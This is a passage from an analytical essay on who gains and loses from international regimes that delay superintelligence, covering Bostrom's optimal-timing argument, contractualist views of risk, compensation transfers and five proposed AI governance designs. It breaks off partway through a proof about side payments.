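Treating a state as one party can also hide losses to some of its people. In the four-state example, the poor state gains overall even though its B falls from 20 to 19. If a tenth of its people, who have 2 of the 20 units, bear the whole reduction, their expected value drops from 1.6 to 0.95, while everyone else's rises from 14.4 to 17.1.

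The opposite could happen in the capable excluded state. Suppose a fifth of its people work for AI companies or invest in them, hold 24 of its 60 units, and bear the entire loss of 18. The other four-fifths keep their 36 units and become safer, so their expected value rises from 28.8 to 34.2. The state's expected value falls by 8.1, but most of its citizens gain. Its government could sincerely oppose the regime as bad for the country while a referendum approved it.

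A rule that every person must gain would block almost any regime. A rule that most people must gain is easier to meet, but counting people can give a very different result from counting states. About half of the world's people live in seven countries, so a regime could benefit most of humanity while more than 180 states lost, or benefit nearly every state while harming about half of humanity.

### Bostrom's case for an early launch

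People also differ in how long they can wait for the benefits of AI. If superintelligence could cure most diseases, some people would die because a regime delayed it, even if the delay did not make them poorer.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) examines this problem from a person-affecting perspective, which here means counting only the interests of people who already exist. From this perspective, he argues that building superintelligence is less like playing Russian roulette than like having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because everyone alive today will die without some medical breakthrough.

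The simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, Bostrom assumes that medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

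This is true if x is below about 97 percent. The threshold is high because the assumed gain in lifespan is enormous. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would be 33 percent.

Bostrom then lets the launch date vary. Safety research reduces the risk every year, but people keep dying in the meantime. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, Bostrom's formula gives a best delay of about eight months. If it starts at 50 percent, the best delay is a little over nine years. More elaborate versions account for people caring less about the distant future, better quality of life after a launch, and faster safety progress once researchers can test the finished system. Bostrom tentatively advises moving quickly toward AGI and then being ready to pause briefly before deploying it fully.

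The best launch date differs from person to person. Old and sick people are more likely to die while they wait. Poor people have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from the abundance that might follow a successful one. Bostrom therefore argues that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, and that giving extra weight to the worst off would shorten the best delay for the world as a whole. According to Bostrom, people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich ones, even though poor countries have younger populations.

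Bostrom rejects one argument for a longer delay, that seventy years make a full life and further years add little. If that were true, the old would have little to gain from an early launch and the young would have a lot to lose. He thinks people may undervalue extra years only because they associate old age with illness and loneliness. Even today, more than two-thirds of the hospital patients over 80 in one study would give up at most a month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

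### How long a delay is worthwhile

The following calculation is not Bostrom's, but it simplifies the same idea to show how a regime could help one population and harm another. Suppose a race would launch superintelligence today with a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, and a regime would delay the launch by D years and reduce the risk to 5 percent. Count only life after a successful launch. If a person's chance of dying is m per year, their chance of surviving the delay is e^(−mD), where e is about 2.718. They gain from the regime if:

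0.95 × e^(−mD) > 0.80

Taking logarithms, we find that m × D must be below 0.172. If m stays constant, a person with 40 years left on average has an m of 1/40, so the longest worthwhile delay is 0.172 × 40, or 6.9 years. In the race, everyone has an 80 percent chance of living to see a successful launch. The table compares this with a regime that delays the launch by six years.

| Remaining life expectancy | Longest worthwhile delay | Chance of living to see a successful launch after six years |
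|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1.7 years | 52.1 percent |
| 20 years | 3.4 years | 70.4 percent |
| 30 years | 5.2 years | 77.8 percent |
| 40 years | 6.9 years | 81.8 percent |
| 60 years | 10.3 years | 86.0 percent |

A six-year delay helps a population that expects 40 more years of life and harms one that expects 30. If the first population lives in a rich country and the second in a poor one, the regime fails the party-by-party test even though neither country loses income.

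Exclusion could make the delay longer for some countries. Bostrom mentions that citizens of the country leading AI development might benefit more than others but leaves this outside the paper's scope. Suppose companies in the leading state waited three years after launch to sell new treatments abroad, and that in a race, competition would have prevented this lag. People in an excluded state would then wait nine years instead of six. With a remaining life expectancy of 40 years, they would have a 75.9 percent chance of living to receive the treatments and would be worse off than in the race.

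The gain from a six-year delay is also fragile for people alive today because the delay might never end. Bostrom worries that an international ban could lead humanity to give up superintelligence permanently. For the population with 40 years left to live, a 2.2 percent chance of this would be enough to cancel the gain.

But the calculation probably exaggerates how much is lost by waiting. Bostrom puts the number of deaths at 170,000 a day, which is about 0.8 percent of the world's population a year, far below the 2.5 percent implied by an m of 1/40. The model spreads deaths evenly over time, whereas most people's chance of dying stays low until they are old. At 0.8 percent a year, a delay of more than 20 years would be worthwhile. A rich country with many old people can have a higher death rate than a poor country with many young ones, and would then have more reason to hurry. The conflict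 between old and young is more robust, because someone with a 10 percent chance of dying each year gains only if the delay is shorter than 1.7 years, whichever country they live in.

The harm to the population with 30 years left also depends on the assumption of radical life extension. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the years they lived during the delay would matter much more, and a six-year delay would benefit both populations.

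### Objections to counting only years of life

Haggstrom's strongest complaint in *Full speed ahead!* is that Bostrom considers only people alive today. The complaint applies equally to the calculation above. Counting future generations would favor the regime, because they lose nothing from deaths that occur before they are born and gain from the lower risk of extinction. Bostrom is open about the omission. In a preface to an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he advises readers not to fixate on the numbers and leaves an analysis that includes future people for later work. Haggstrom thinks this doesn't excuse publishing the case for speed first.

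Bostrom also measures people's well-being rather than what they want. Haggstrom doubts that an ordinary person would accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to 1,000. Many people care about their grandchildren, or about humanity continuing after them. Bostrom suggests that concern for relatives roughly cancels out, since young people care about their parents and grandparents too, but concern for people who don't exist yet cannot cancel out this way. The calculation above has the same weakness, since an 80-year-old it counts as a loser might gladly accept the delay for a grandchild's sake.

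Haggstrom's third objection is that Bostrom says nothing about consent. Requiring everyone on Earth to consent would amount to a ban on superintelligence, so Haggstrom asks for a solid majority of the world's population. This objection limits what a government may do with the estimate of who gains, but doesn't change the estimate itself. A health ministry that found a faster launch to be in its citizens' interest would still not have their permission to risk their lives. A majority requirement gives a small state limited protection, since most of humanity might approve a regime that most South Koreans opposed.

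Another difficulty is how Bostrom's model treats risk. He notes that the risk of everyone dying could be replaced by the expected share of humanity that dies. The model, like the calculation above, therefore gives the same value to a 20 percent chance that everyone dies and to the certain death of a randomly chosen fifth of humanity. Many people would think it far worse to choose a policy that was certain to kill more than a billion people. Others would prefer that policy, because the survivors could rebuild. Both views imply that something matters besides each person's chances.

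### The regime as insurance

A homeowner who buys fire insurance usually ends the year poorer and doesn't regret it. A capable excluded state could view a restrictive regime the same way, as giving up income to reduce the risk of catastrophe. The example assumes that the regime never causes a catastrophe that the race would have avoided. The table shows what each state gains or loses, depending on what would have happened in the race.

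| State | Race would have ended safely (80 percent) | Regime prevents a catastrophe (15 percent) | Catastrophe either way (5 percent) | Expected change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | +10 | +110 | 0 | +24.5 |
| Ally | 0 | +50 | 0 | +7.5 |
| Poor state | −1 | +19 | 0 | +2.05 |
| Capable excluded state | −18 | +42 | 0 | −8.1 |

In the 80 percent of cases where the race would have ended safely, the capable excluded state has 42 instead of 60. The poor state is also slightly worse off in these cases, though it gains on average. If the party-by-party test used actual results, two states would probably fail it instead of one.

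The regime is good insurance for the poor state, but the capable excluded state gives up 18 units for protection worth about 9.5 (its tolerable loss of 15.8 percent, multiplied by 60). A cautious government might still accept, as homeowners accept premiums that exceed their expected losses. If the government valued outcomes by the square root of B, the race would be worth 6.20 and the regime 6.16, so it would be nearly indifferent. If it were slightly more risk-averse, it would choose the regime without compensation. But unlike a homeowner offered a policy at almost twice its expected value, an excluded state may not be able to refuse.

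The homeowner also knows at the end of the year whether the house burned down, whereas an excluded state never learns whether the regime spared it a catastrophe. If the regime is in force and no catastrophe occurs, there is an 84.2 percent chance that the race would have been safe too and a 15.8 percent chance that the regime saved everyone. South Korea could not tell which was true. Its voters would see the companies that had closed, and politicians who wanted to leave the regime could always argue that the danger had been imaginary.

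That argument would be unfair if it relied only on how things turned out. A sensible precaution doesn't become a mistake because the danger might not have materialized. But an excluded state that would lose on average across the possible outcomes could object to the regime before the outcome is known.

### Judging by the risk or by the result

Scanlon and other contractualists have debated a similar question. Ex ante contractualists judge a risky policy by each person's prospects before anyone knows the outcome. Ex post contractualists consider the harms they expect people to end up suffering, even if nobody can yet say who will be harmed.

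Frick (2015) defends the ex ante view in *Contractualism and social risk*. In one of Frick's cases, described in Rüger (2018), *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, a million children will die of a virus without a vaccine. One vaccine would save them all but leave each with a paralyzed leg. Another would give each child a 99.9 percent chance of full health and a 0.1 percent chance of death. An ex post contractualist chooses the first, because about a thousand children would die with the second and dying is much worse than losing the use of a leg.

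Frick chooses the second vaccine. If full health has a value of 10, life with a paralyzed leg 8 and death 0, the first vaccine has an expected value of 8 for each child and the second 9.99. A guardian who cared only about one child would therefore choose the second. Doctors could tell even the parents of a child who died that they had done what was best for that child given what they knew. Rüger notes that Scanlon, who once took the ex post view, changed position and credited an earlier version of Frick's article.

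The founders of an AI regime could offer this justification to the poor state, even if the race would in fact have been safe, but not to the capable excluded state, whose expected value they had knowingly reduced. So the ex ante view answers complaints based on hindsight, but not the excluded state's main complaint.

It can also justify too much. Rüger imagines a villain who has locked 26 hostages in glass boxes. You must let the villain either kill the person in the last box or give the other 25 a minor but permanent injury that lowers each one's well-being from 10 to 9.5. If you know that Zeta is in the last box, contractualists agree that you should save Zeta. Now suppose the boxes are opaque and each hostage is equally likely to be in the last one. Each hostage's expected well-being is 9.62 if you let the villain kill the person in that box, and 9.52 if you save that person. Frick's view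 then implies that you should sacrifice a life to prevent 25 minor injuries, merely because you don't know whose life it is.

In *Intertwined Fates and Why Ex-Ante Contractualism Cannot Handle Them*, Ossenkopp (2026) traces such results to links between people's outcomes. In one case, a vaccine will kill the ten people who have a certain gene and save everyone else from losing a finger, but nobody knows who has the gene. If the population is large enough, vaccination improves everyone's prospects. Yet Ossenkopp argues that the ex ante view ignores a conflict of interest between the people with the gene and those without it.

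The founders know which state will lose, and its hypothetical consent is a poor substitute for compensation. They might defend exclusion on the basis of such consent, saying that every country would have accepted the regime before anyone knew which countries would lead in AI. In the four-state example, a country with an equal chance of being any of the four would expect to gain about 6.5.

*Good reasons for losers* (Spiekermann 2022) argues that people who lose from a lottery or a social risk should be able to hear, truthfully, that "the result could easily have gone the other way". Equal chances that merely reflect ignorance often don't meet this standard, and this defense doesn't meet it either. No draw selected South Korea for exclusion, so no one could truthfully tell its government that it could easily have been included.

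Similar doubts apply to the risk of catastrophe. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* argues for discounting complaints by objective risk, not by our ignorance. Much of the risk from AI may be ignorance, because whether a training method would produce a safe superintelligence could already depend on facts nobody has discovered. The objective risk might then be close to zero or close to 100 percent. If it were close to zero, the excluded state would have given up 30 percent of B for almost nothing. But governments can't act on facts they don't have, so an estimate such as 20 percent is still the best guide to whether to adopt a regime.

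The ex post view also has problems. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, discusses air travel, which will eventually injure someone on the ground with falling debris. If that person's injury outweighs each passenger's benefit from flying, and no one compensates them, the ex post view implies that planes should be banned. An AI race is a different kind of problem because it might kill everyone or nobody. Endörfer treats a harm as foreseeable when it is almost certain that at least one person will suffer it. A catastrophe with a 20 percent chance is not foreseeable in this sense, while the excluded state's loss of income is nearly certain. An ex post contractualist who ignored unforeseeable harms would therefore have to side with the excluded state, however many people a race might kill. It is more sensible to discount such harms by their probability,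 as Endörfer allows. An ex post contractualist would then treat the catastrophe in much the same way as an ex ante one.

### The people with the strongest complaints

If the parties are persons, the ex ante view makes any delay hard to justify. Under the six-year delay in the table, the chance of living to a successful launch falls by 28 percentage points for someone with 10 years left and rises by only 6 points for someone with 60 years left. If the strongest individual complaint decided the matter, the delay would be wrong no matter how many young people it protected. Even a delay of a few months would be too long for a patient with a year to live.

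Frick faces a version of this problem. A trapped miner, Jones, will die without an expensive rescue. The same money could reduce the risk of a fatal accident from 3 to 1 percent for 100 future miners, saving about two lives. Frick would rescue Jones because his complaint is the strongest. But if there were 1,000 future miners, and the money could save about 20 lives, Frick accepts that the ex ante view goes too far and that other principles, such as avoiding a much greater loss of life, should also count. Rüger replies that ex post contractualists could use the same principles, and that a theory that relies on them this heavily has little value on its own.

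John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, reaches a milder verdict. The paradox is a conflict between saving the greater number and saving those most at risk. John finds that ex ante contractualism fits our intuitions in many such cases, but perhaps not all, and concludes that it can identify important considerations but is not a complete ethics of risk. That seems right for AI, where the complaints of people who will die during a delay deserve weight but shouldn't give the sickest person alive a veto over every precaution.

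### Paying for the risk or for the harm

Compensation can remove some of these conflicts. In *Nonconsequentialist Precaution*, Morgan-Knapp (2015) proposes that regulators should permit a risky activity only if nobody's expected value from it is negative. This rule resembles the party-by-party test applied to persons. Amish farmers, for example, gain nothing from air travel and run a tiny risk that a plane will fall on them. Regulators could still allow flights if they taxed them to pay for something the Amish want, such as better access to medical care. They could also make companies pay in advance into a fund for future victims.

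This rule counts against the race as well as the regime. Racing states put everyone else at risk, including people who will gain little from AI, and no fund could compensate anyone after extinction. Morgan-Knapp observes that people who die almost instantly have to be paid before the harm. Racing governments would therefore have to pay the rest of the world in advance, and none has offered to.

Endörfer asks whether an advance payment is enough. Jeb, an Amish farmer, faces a one-in-a-million risk of losing an arm to falling debris. Suppose $500,000 would fully compensate for the injury. Airlines could promise to pay that sum to anyone they injured, or give everyone at risk 50 cents now and nothing later. Both offers have the same expected value, so a risk-neutral person has no reason to prefer the promise. Yet it would be callous to tell Jeb, after the accident, that the 50 cents had already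 compensated him. Endörfer considers replies based on fear and risk aversion, but argues that a slightly larger advance payment could often cover both and still leave Jeb with almost nothing for the loss of his arm.

An excluded state could be in Jeb's position, because nobody knows in advance how valuable frontier AI will be. Suppose the state's loss of 18 units is an average, and the real loss is equally likely to be 6 or 30. A fixed payment of 18 would leave it 12 units ahead in the first case and 12 short in the second. A country can absorb bad luck better than a farmer can, but a shortfall of 12 would still be a fifth of what the state would have had in a safe race. A payment that rose with the value of frontier AI would protect it better, if governments could agree on how to measure its loss.

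## What proposed AI agreements offer the states they restrict

No government has offered an excluded state a payment that rises with the value of frontier AI. One published plan does promise other countries a share of the wealth that AI creates. Others offer access to AI models, permission to buy chips, or protection from whichever country would have won the race. Five designs show the range:

- The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would halt progress toward superintelligence in every country, under a coalition that the United States and China lead.
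- Plan A comes from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that the forecasting group published in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction. The United States and China regulate AI jointly and put off superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.
- Chips for Peace is a 2024 proposal by the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe for a group led by the United States and its allies. Members would regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits, and use their control of chips to stop outsiders from undermining these commitments.
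- Conjecture and ControlAI, two AI safety organizations, want middle powers to start an agreement themselves without waiting for either superpower.
- The AI Diffusion Framework is the only one of the five that a government issued. The US Commerce Department published these export rules in January 2025 and announced their withdrawal that May.

### Who has to stop

The draft treaty's ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP applies to American and Chinese companies as much as to Korean ones. Plan A also limits everyone, but less tightly. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of its text, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that companies would keep training better models below a ceiling, which the United States and China would raise together. The two countries would stop raising it in the mid-2030s, once AI matched the most brilliant humans, and use that AI to work out how to make superintelligence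 safe.

The Diffusion Framework put no limit on American training runs. It limited other countries' purchases of advanced AI chips and sorted those countries into three tiers:

- Eighteen allies and partners, including South Korea, Japan and Britain, could buy chips almost freely.
- Most other countries had a cap equivalent to roughly 50,000 H100s each through 2027. They included India, Israel, Switzerland and 17 of the EU's 27 members.
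- About two dozen countries, including China, Russia and Iran, could buy practically none.

India and Malta, both in the middle tier, had the same basic import cap. A middle-tier government could double its cap by accepting American terms on security and export controls, and approved companies could import more.

A rule that binds only some countries has trouble passing the party-by-party test, because the leaders keep racing and most of the danger remains. If such a rule lowered the risk of catastrophe from 20 to 19 percent, a state could tolerate losing only 1.2 percent of B, compared with 18.4 percent under a halt that lowered the risk to 2 percent. The Diffusion Framework was arguably part of the race, since one competitor imposed it without any agreement to slow down.

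Under Chips for Peace, South Korea might keep a regulated frontier program and lose little if it were a member. Otherwise, it could lose its supply of chips while members continued their own development.

### Equal rules, unequal losses

A halt that binds everybody still disadvantages some countries more than others, partly because the treaty leaves existing models in use. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Anyone can download many of these, but companies control access to the others. Even when the coalition's technical staff test a model, other parties get no access to it unless its owner agrees. A country without such a model could not train one while the halt lasted, possibly for decades. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Scher and colleagues use as a precedent, has a similar imbalance, since it let five states keep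 weapons that other members had to renounce.

Under the treaty, Korean companies could adapt older open-weight models, but further training of an existing model would need approval above 10²² FLOP and would be illegal above 10²³ FLOP.

South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands would also lose some of the future growth of their chip industries. The treaty bans research into better AI chips and better ways of making them, and it allows limits on annual production. These restrictions would take nothing from a country with no chip industry. Two or three companies dominate the market for the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and two of them, SK Hynix and Samsung, are Korean.

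The treaty would also soften the loss by permitting research on AI for specific purposes, such as drug discovery, medical diagnosis and robots for particular tasks. Brookings thinks middle powers' most realistic opportunity lies in physical and industrial AI, which draws on their strength in manufacturing. If that is right, South Korea might lose less from a halt than its investment in frontier models suggests. A poor country with few factories would gain less from this exception.

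In the earlier version of the four-state example with a worldwide halt, the capable excluded state gives up a larger share of B than the leader does. The halt raises the total by only 3.18, and would lower it if the race risk were below 18.6 percent. That threshold falls to 5.1 percent if future generations are valued at 1,000 units. The capable excluded state gains only if the race risk exceeds 31.4 percent.

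Fear of domination can again reverse the result. If that state expects one country to dominate it in half of the races that avoid catastrophe, it gains 9.16 from a halt that rules out such domination.

### Who decides

The treaty applies the same training rules to every country but gives the United States and China more power over decisions. At first they are the only members of its Executive Council, and each has a veto. American and Chinese inspectors must also both give written approval at the site before a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP can start anywhere. The United States and China could therefore each block the other's runs of this size, as well as South Korea's, but South Korea could not block theirs.

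If South Korea suspected cheating at an American data center, it could ask for an inspection. But the council has to approve inspections by consensus, so as the text stands the United States could block it. The council can also amend the treaty without the agreement of other members, who can recommend changes and attend a review conference every three years.

Scher and colleagues argue that a small council could respond quickly and would reflect the distribution of power among states. The point about speed is fair, because AI changes monthly and a body in which nearly 200 governments had vetoes might never tighten a limit in time. They also expect that the council may admit states with significant power or some special leverage over AI. South Korea could make a case for a seat because of its memory chips, but Malawi could make no similar case.

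Leaving would be hard, because a state has to give 12 months' notice and, under the council's supervision, remove or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. South Korea would have to dismantle much of its largest export industry. The same clause covers the United States and China, but it is hard to see who would make them comply.

A country that never joined would lose access to members' AI chips and chipmaking equipment. If members had credible evidence that any country was working toward superintelligence, they could also take what the treaty calls Protective Actions against it, including sabotage and military strikes as a last resort. The council would review whether each action was justified, so the United States would help judge its own strikes. In a separate post, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues that a coalition that controlled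 advanced chips, factories and cloud access could make a halt effective without worldwide adoption. The founders therefore might not need South Korea's consent, though they would like to have it.

Plan A has a looser procedure. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* quotes a passage in which governments ban whatever training practices a majority of nations, "weighted by bargaining clout," consider unsafe. In the scenario's example, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to learn on the job. American regulators think it is too dangerous and Chinese regulators disagree, so the two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other until both countries ban it.

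One objection in the critique is that international agreements are supposed to produce something better than a contest of strength. The World Trade Organization's dispute settlement procedure, for instance, is meant to allow outcomes that the balance of power alone would not. Another objection is that neither superpower is likely to let other countries cast the deciding vote. One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose, would welcome a better proposal, and considered even this loose arrangement a significant improvement on the present.

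That may be true for the world as a whole, but weighting by clout is a particular problem for an excluded state. If South Korea closed its frontier companies to join, it would have less clout in every later decision, including those about what it receives. A commenter on the critique argues more generally that governments able to carry out such a plan would benefit more from a version that concentrates power in their own hands.

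The United States alone decided to impose the Diffusion Framework's chip caps and to withdraw them. Governments in the middle tier had no vote on either decision. The Commerce Department announced the withdrawal two days before companies had to start complying, and said the rules would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status." The withdrawal gave those countries no right to buy chips in the future.

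### What the other states receive

Under the treaty, members can own and make AI chips under supervision, trade them with each other, and keep using existing AI. Scher and colleagues mention security and access to AI infrastructure as possible further incentives, and economic sanctions if these are not enough. Members of the Executive Council pay for the coalition's regular budget, so other members don't have to fund the central bureaucracy, but each country has to set up its own agency to police research.

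South Korea would have most of these benefits in a race anyway, since it can already buy chips and run models. They are gains only compared with being outside the regime, so a state can have good reason to join and still end up worse off than it would be in a race.

No article of the treaty compensates a state for its losses. The commentary mentions compensation for American chip owners, because the US Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes. In one of the hypothetical early stages that Scher and colleagues sketch, governments would pool resources so that countries could benefit from advances in AI without paying for fully independent programs. This comes closer to what an excluded state needs, but the treaty contains nothing like it.

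Under the agreement proposed in *Introducing Plan A*, other countries would become "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers." In return for following the rules, they would get data centers on their territory, access to AI and a share of future wealth. Alexander calls this a nice gesture that isn't strictly necessary, since no other country can do much with AI.

The share could be enormous. According to a footnote in the scenario, quoted in a comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement, world output and the average person's real wealth both grow about 200-fold during the 2030s. Alexander argues that there would be enough surplus to satisfy everyone. But the average would rise just as much if one country kept nearly all the gains, so we can't infer from it how South Korea would fare. A race that avoided catastrophe might also make the world far richer. If the risk of catastrophe is 20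 percent in a race and 5 percent under Plan A, South Korea needs at least 84.2 percent of what it would have had after a successful race to be no worse off under the plan. If the race would have made it 200 times richer, becoming 100 times richer under Plan A would leave it worse off by this measure.

Plan A could also benefit South Korea in ways that the four-state example leaves out. According to a reply to the critique, the plan would give more companies in more countries access to frontier AI. Companies would also have to publish their research, which would help those that trail. If Korean companies reached the frontier this way, South Korea would not be an excluded state. But the plan bans new advanced open-weight models, which would hurt countries that rely on free ones. The reply's author thinks the plan would still work without this ban.

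In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman writes that the plan would give China access to algorithms, time for its companies to catch up, and eventually a place near the frontier. He argues that these concessions would make the deal unacceptable in Washington. China and South Korea both trail the United States, but the plan gives China reasons to sign because the deal can't work without it, while it offers South Korea benefits only as a courtesy.

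Hosting data centers brings a country risks as well as benefits. According to the critique, Plan A relies on the United States and China each being able to destroy the other's computing power, though doing so would mean losing its own. A host country would then have a military target on its soil. In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario, one commenter refers to a proposal to put all the data centers in Mongolia under the threat of Chinese bombing, and worries about how stock markets would react, though Mongolians would face the greater risk. Scher and colleagues raise a similar option, in which governments would move important AI infrastructure to third countries where others could confiscate or destroy it if a party withdrew. In both proposals, the third country is mainly a convenient location, but its government could reasonably ask for rent, protection and a veto over what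 happens there.

O'Keefe makes sharing benefits one of the three main commitments of Chips for Peace, and wants members to share especially with states that would not benefit by default. This helps poor states more than it helps states that lose from the restrictions. If the leader in the original four-state example gave the poor state 5 units, the capable excluded state would be no better off, so its complaint would remain.

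The Diffusion Framework offered middle-tier governments a larger chip allowance in exchange for cooperation. Countries such as India and Poland had not faced a national cap before, so the offer restored part of the access that the same rule had removed.

### An agreement led by middle powers

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) defines an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but can influence how companies deploy their models, for example through the size of its market. Conjecture and ControlAI propose using such leverage against the superpowers. Members of their proposed agreement would stop selling AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of AI services from them. Penalties for continuing dangerous research would escalate in steps to complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, members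 could claim a right to self-defense.

The agreement would take effect once its signatories accounted for at least 20 percent of both world GDP and world population. The EU, Japan and Britain together have enough GDP, but they would need India or several other populous countries to reach the population threshold. Poorer countries would therefore have bargaining power over the terms, which they lack under both American-Chinese designs.

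The case for joining depends on how a middle power expects to fare in a race. A companion paper, *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, assumes that access to AI capabilities overwhelmingly determines geopolitical outcomes, and that the leader's advantage can only grow once AI has automated most AI research. Under these assumptions, a middle power could do little except ally with a superpower and hope the winner respected its sovereignty.

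Suppose the capable excluded state fears domination in half of the races that avoid catastrophe, so it expects 32 from the race. Joining the coalition provokes retaliation that reduces its B by 6 units, whether or not the coalition succeeds. The state then expects 35.28 if the coalition brings about a worldwide halt and 27.2 if the coalition fails and the race continues. Joining is worthwhile only if success is at least 59 percent likely. A state that does not fear domination expects 48 from the race, so it should not join even if success is certain.

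Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, doubts that the plan would succeed. Leicht sees no way that the US government would let other countries dictate its AI policy, and notes that the plan involves threatening to sabotage an ally's critical digital infrastructure. The United States could also pressure members one at a time and reward the first to leave. Heavy penalties for leaving might hold the coalition together, but they would trap any member that found itself worse off.

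Despite these serious practical problems, this is the only one of the five designs in which countries like South Korea would write the rules from the start.

### What other governments have said

Official statements from 2025 and 2026 give some idea of what governments outside the leading group would want from an agreement.

The European Union objected to the Diffusion Framework the day the United States announced it. Two senior members of the European Commission, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, said they were concerned about restrictions on some member states' access to advanced chips. They argued that selling chips to the whole EU without limits was in America's interest, and that the EU was an economic opportunity and not a security risk.

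A month later, at the AI summit in Paris, Canada, Japan, India, China and several European countries backed a statement calling for open and inclusive AI and for governments to prevent monopolies. The United States and Britain refused to sign, as ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement* reports. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, told the summit that governance also means ensuring access for all, especially in the Global South, where computing power, skills, data and money are scarcest. In April 2025, African governments meeting in Kigali proposed a $60 billion fund to develop AI on the continent.

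In January 2026, Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney told the World Economic Forum in Davos that Canada was working with like-minded democracies on AI so that they would not have to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers," meaning dominant states and giant cloud companies. The following month, the declaration from the New Delhi AI summit took note of a charter on the "democratic diffusion" of AI. The charter aims to widen access to basic AI resources, but it is voluntary.

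The concern predates these statements. Bennett School's *AIxGeo Plural Pragmatism Report* (2026) examined 327 official documents issued by the African Union, the G20 and two Asian and Pacific groupings from 2015 to 2024. It concludes that much of the world rejects having to choose between two camps and is building its own approach around practical needs, such as farming and informal work.

None of these governments was responding to a proposal for a worldwide halt, so their statements don't show whether they would accept one. But they want different things. Cheap access to American models might satisfy a government that mainly lacks computing power. It would do much less for Canada, which wants to avoid depending on a few foreign suppliers, or for EU members that object to having a lower status than their neighbors. A regime that offered every country the same package would probably leave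 some dissatisfied.

### The designs against the two tests

Scher and colleagues write as though every country would gain. They expect that reluctant governments will sign once they understand the danger, and think even a 10 percent chance of extinction should persuade people. But by the tolerable-loss calculation, a 10 percent chance would justify a state giving up at most 10 percent of B, and some states might lose more. They also recognize that militarily and economically powerful countries will join only if the treaty serves their interests. In effect, they apply Posner and Weisbach's feasibility principle to powerful countries and justify the treaty to the others by the danger to humanity.

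Plan A secures China's agreement by making the deal attractive to it, and relies on abundance to satisfy everyone else. Conjecture and ControlAI argue that their agreement is in the interest of most middle powers. They come close to applying the test that every party must benefit, but only to members and not to superpowers. O'Keefe wants benefits to spread widely but doesn't require each state to do at least as well as it would in a race. The Diffusion Framework put American security first.

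The table compares each design with an uncoordinated race. "No verdict" means that the answer depends on something the design leaves open.

| Design | Aggregate test | Party-by-party test |
|---|---|---|
| Halt by Scher and colleagues | Passes in the four-state example if the race risk exceeds 18.6 percent | Fails in the example unless the race risk exceeds 31.4 percent |
| Plan A | Passes if its forecasts of growth and safety are right | No verdict: depends on each country's share of the wealth |
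| Chips for Peace | No verdict: depends on how far members' rules reduce the risk | No verdict for members; outsiders that lose their chips probably fail to gain |
| Middle-power agreement | No verdict: depends on whether the superpowers give in | Fails if a superpower prefers to race; middle powers gain only if they fear domination and the coalition is likely to succeed |
| Diffusion Framework | No verdict: its effect on the risk of catastrophe is unclear | Probably fails, because of losses in the middle and bottom tiers |

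## How much compensation would close the gap

Some of these designs could fail the party-by-party test as written but pass it if the winners paid the losers. In the four-state example, the winners gain 34.05 and the capable excluded state loses 8.1, so the winners can easily cover that loss. They may not be able to cover it if the race is less dangerous or much of the money never arrives.

### The break-even transfer

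Suppose the other states pay the capable excluded state T units under the regime, provided that no catastrophe occurs. Its expected value is then (1 − p_regime) × (B_regime + T). It breaks even when this equals what it expects from the race, (1 − p_race) × B_race. Solving for T gives:

T = B_race × (1 − p_race) / (1 − p_regime) − B_regime

With a race risk of 20 percent and a regime risk of 5 percent, T is 60 × 0.80 / 0.95 − 42, or 8.5. This is slightly more than the expected loss of 8.1 because there is a 5 percent chance that a catastrophe prevents the payment.

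The same formula gives the most that each winner could pay without ending up worse off: 25.8 for the leader, 7.9 for the ally and 2.2 for the poor state. Together they could pay 35.8. After giving the excluded state 8.5, they would have a surplus of 27.3.

A leading state might need compensation too. In *Part III* of a study of tamper-resistant AI chips, Aarne and Petrie (2025) model two rivals that each value cooperation at 1, winning a race at 1.5, and losing it or suffering a catastrophe at 0. If the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent and the leader has an 80 percent chance of winning when none occurs, the race is worth 1.08 to the leader, so it prefers racing to cooperation. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the laggard could offer concessions. The leader needs only 0.08, and the laggard could offer up to 0.73, because it expects 0.27 from the race and 1 from cooperation.

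### When payments make the two tests agree

If states can transfer value without loss and agree on the risks, a regime passes the aggregate test exactly when some set of payments would leave every party better off than in the race.

To prove this, let g be a state's expected gain from the regime before any payments, which is negative if the state loses. Let t be the expected value of what it receives in payments, which is negative if it pays. Payments only move value between states, so the t's sum to zero.

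- Suppose some set of payments leaves every state better off, so g + t is positive for each one. Adding these sums together cancels the t's. The g's must therefore add up to more than zero, and the regime passes the aggregate test.
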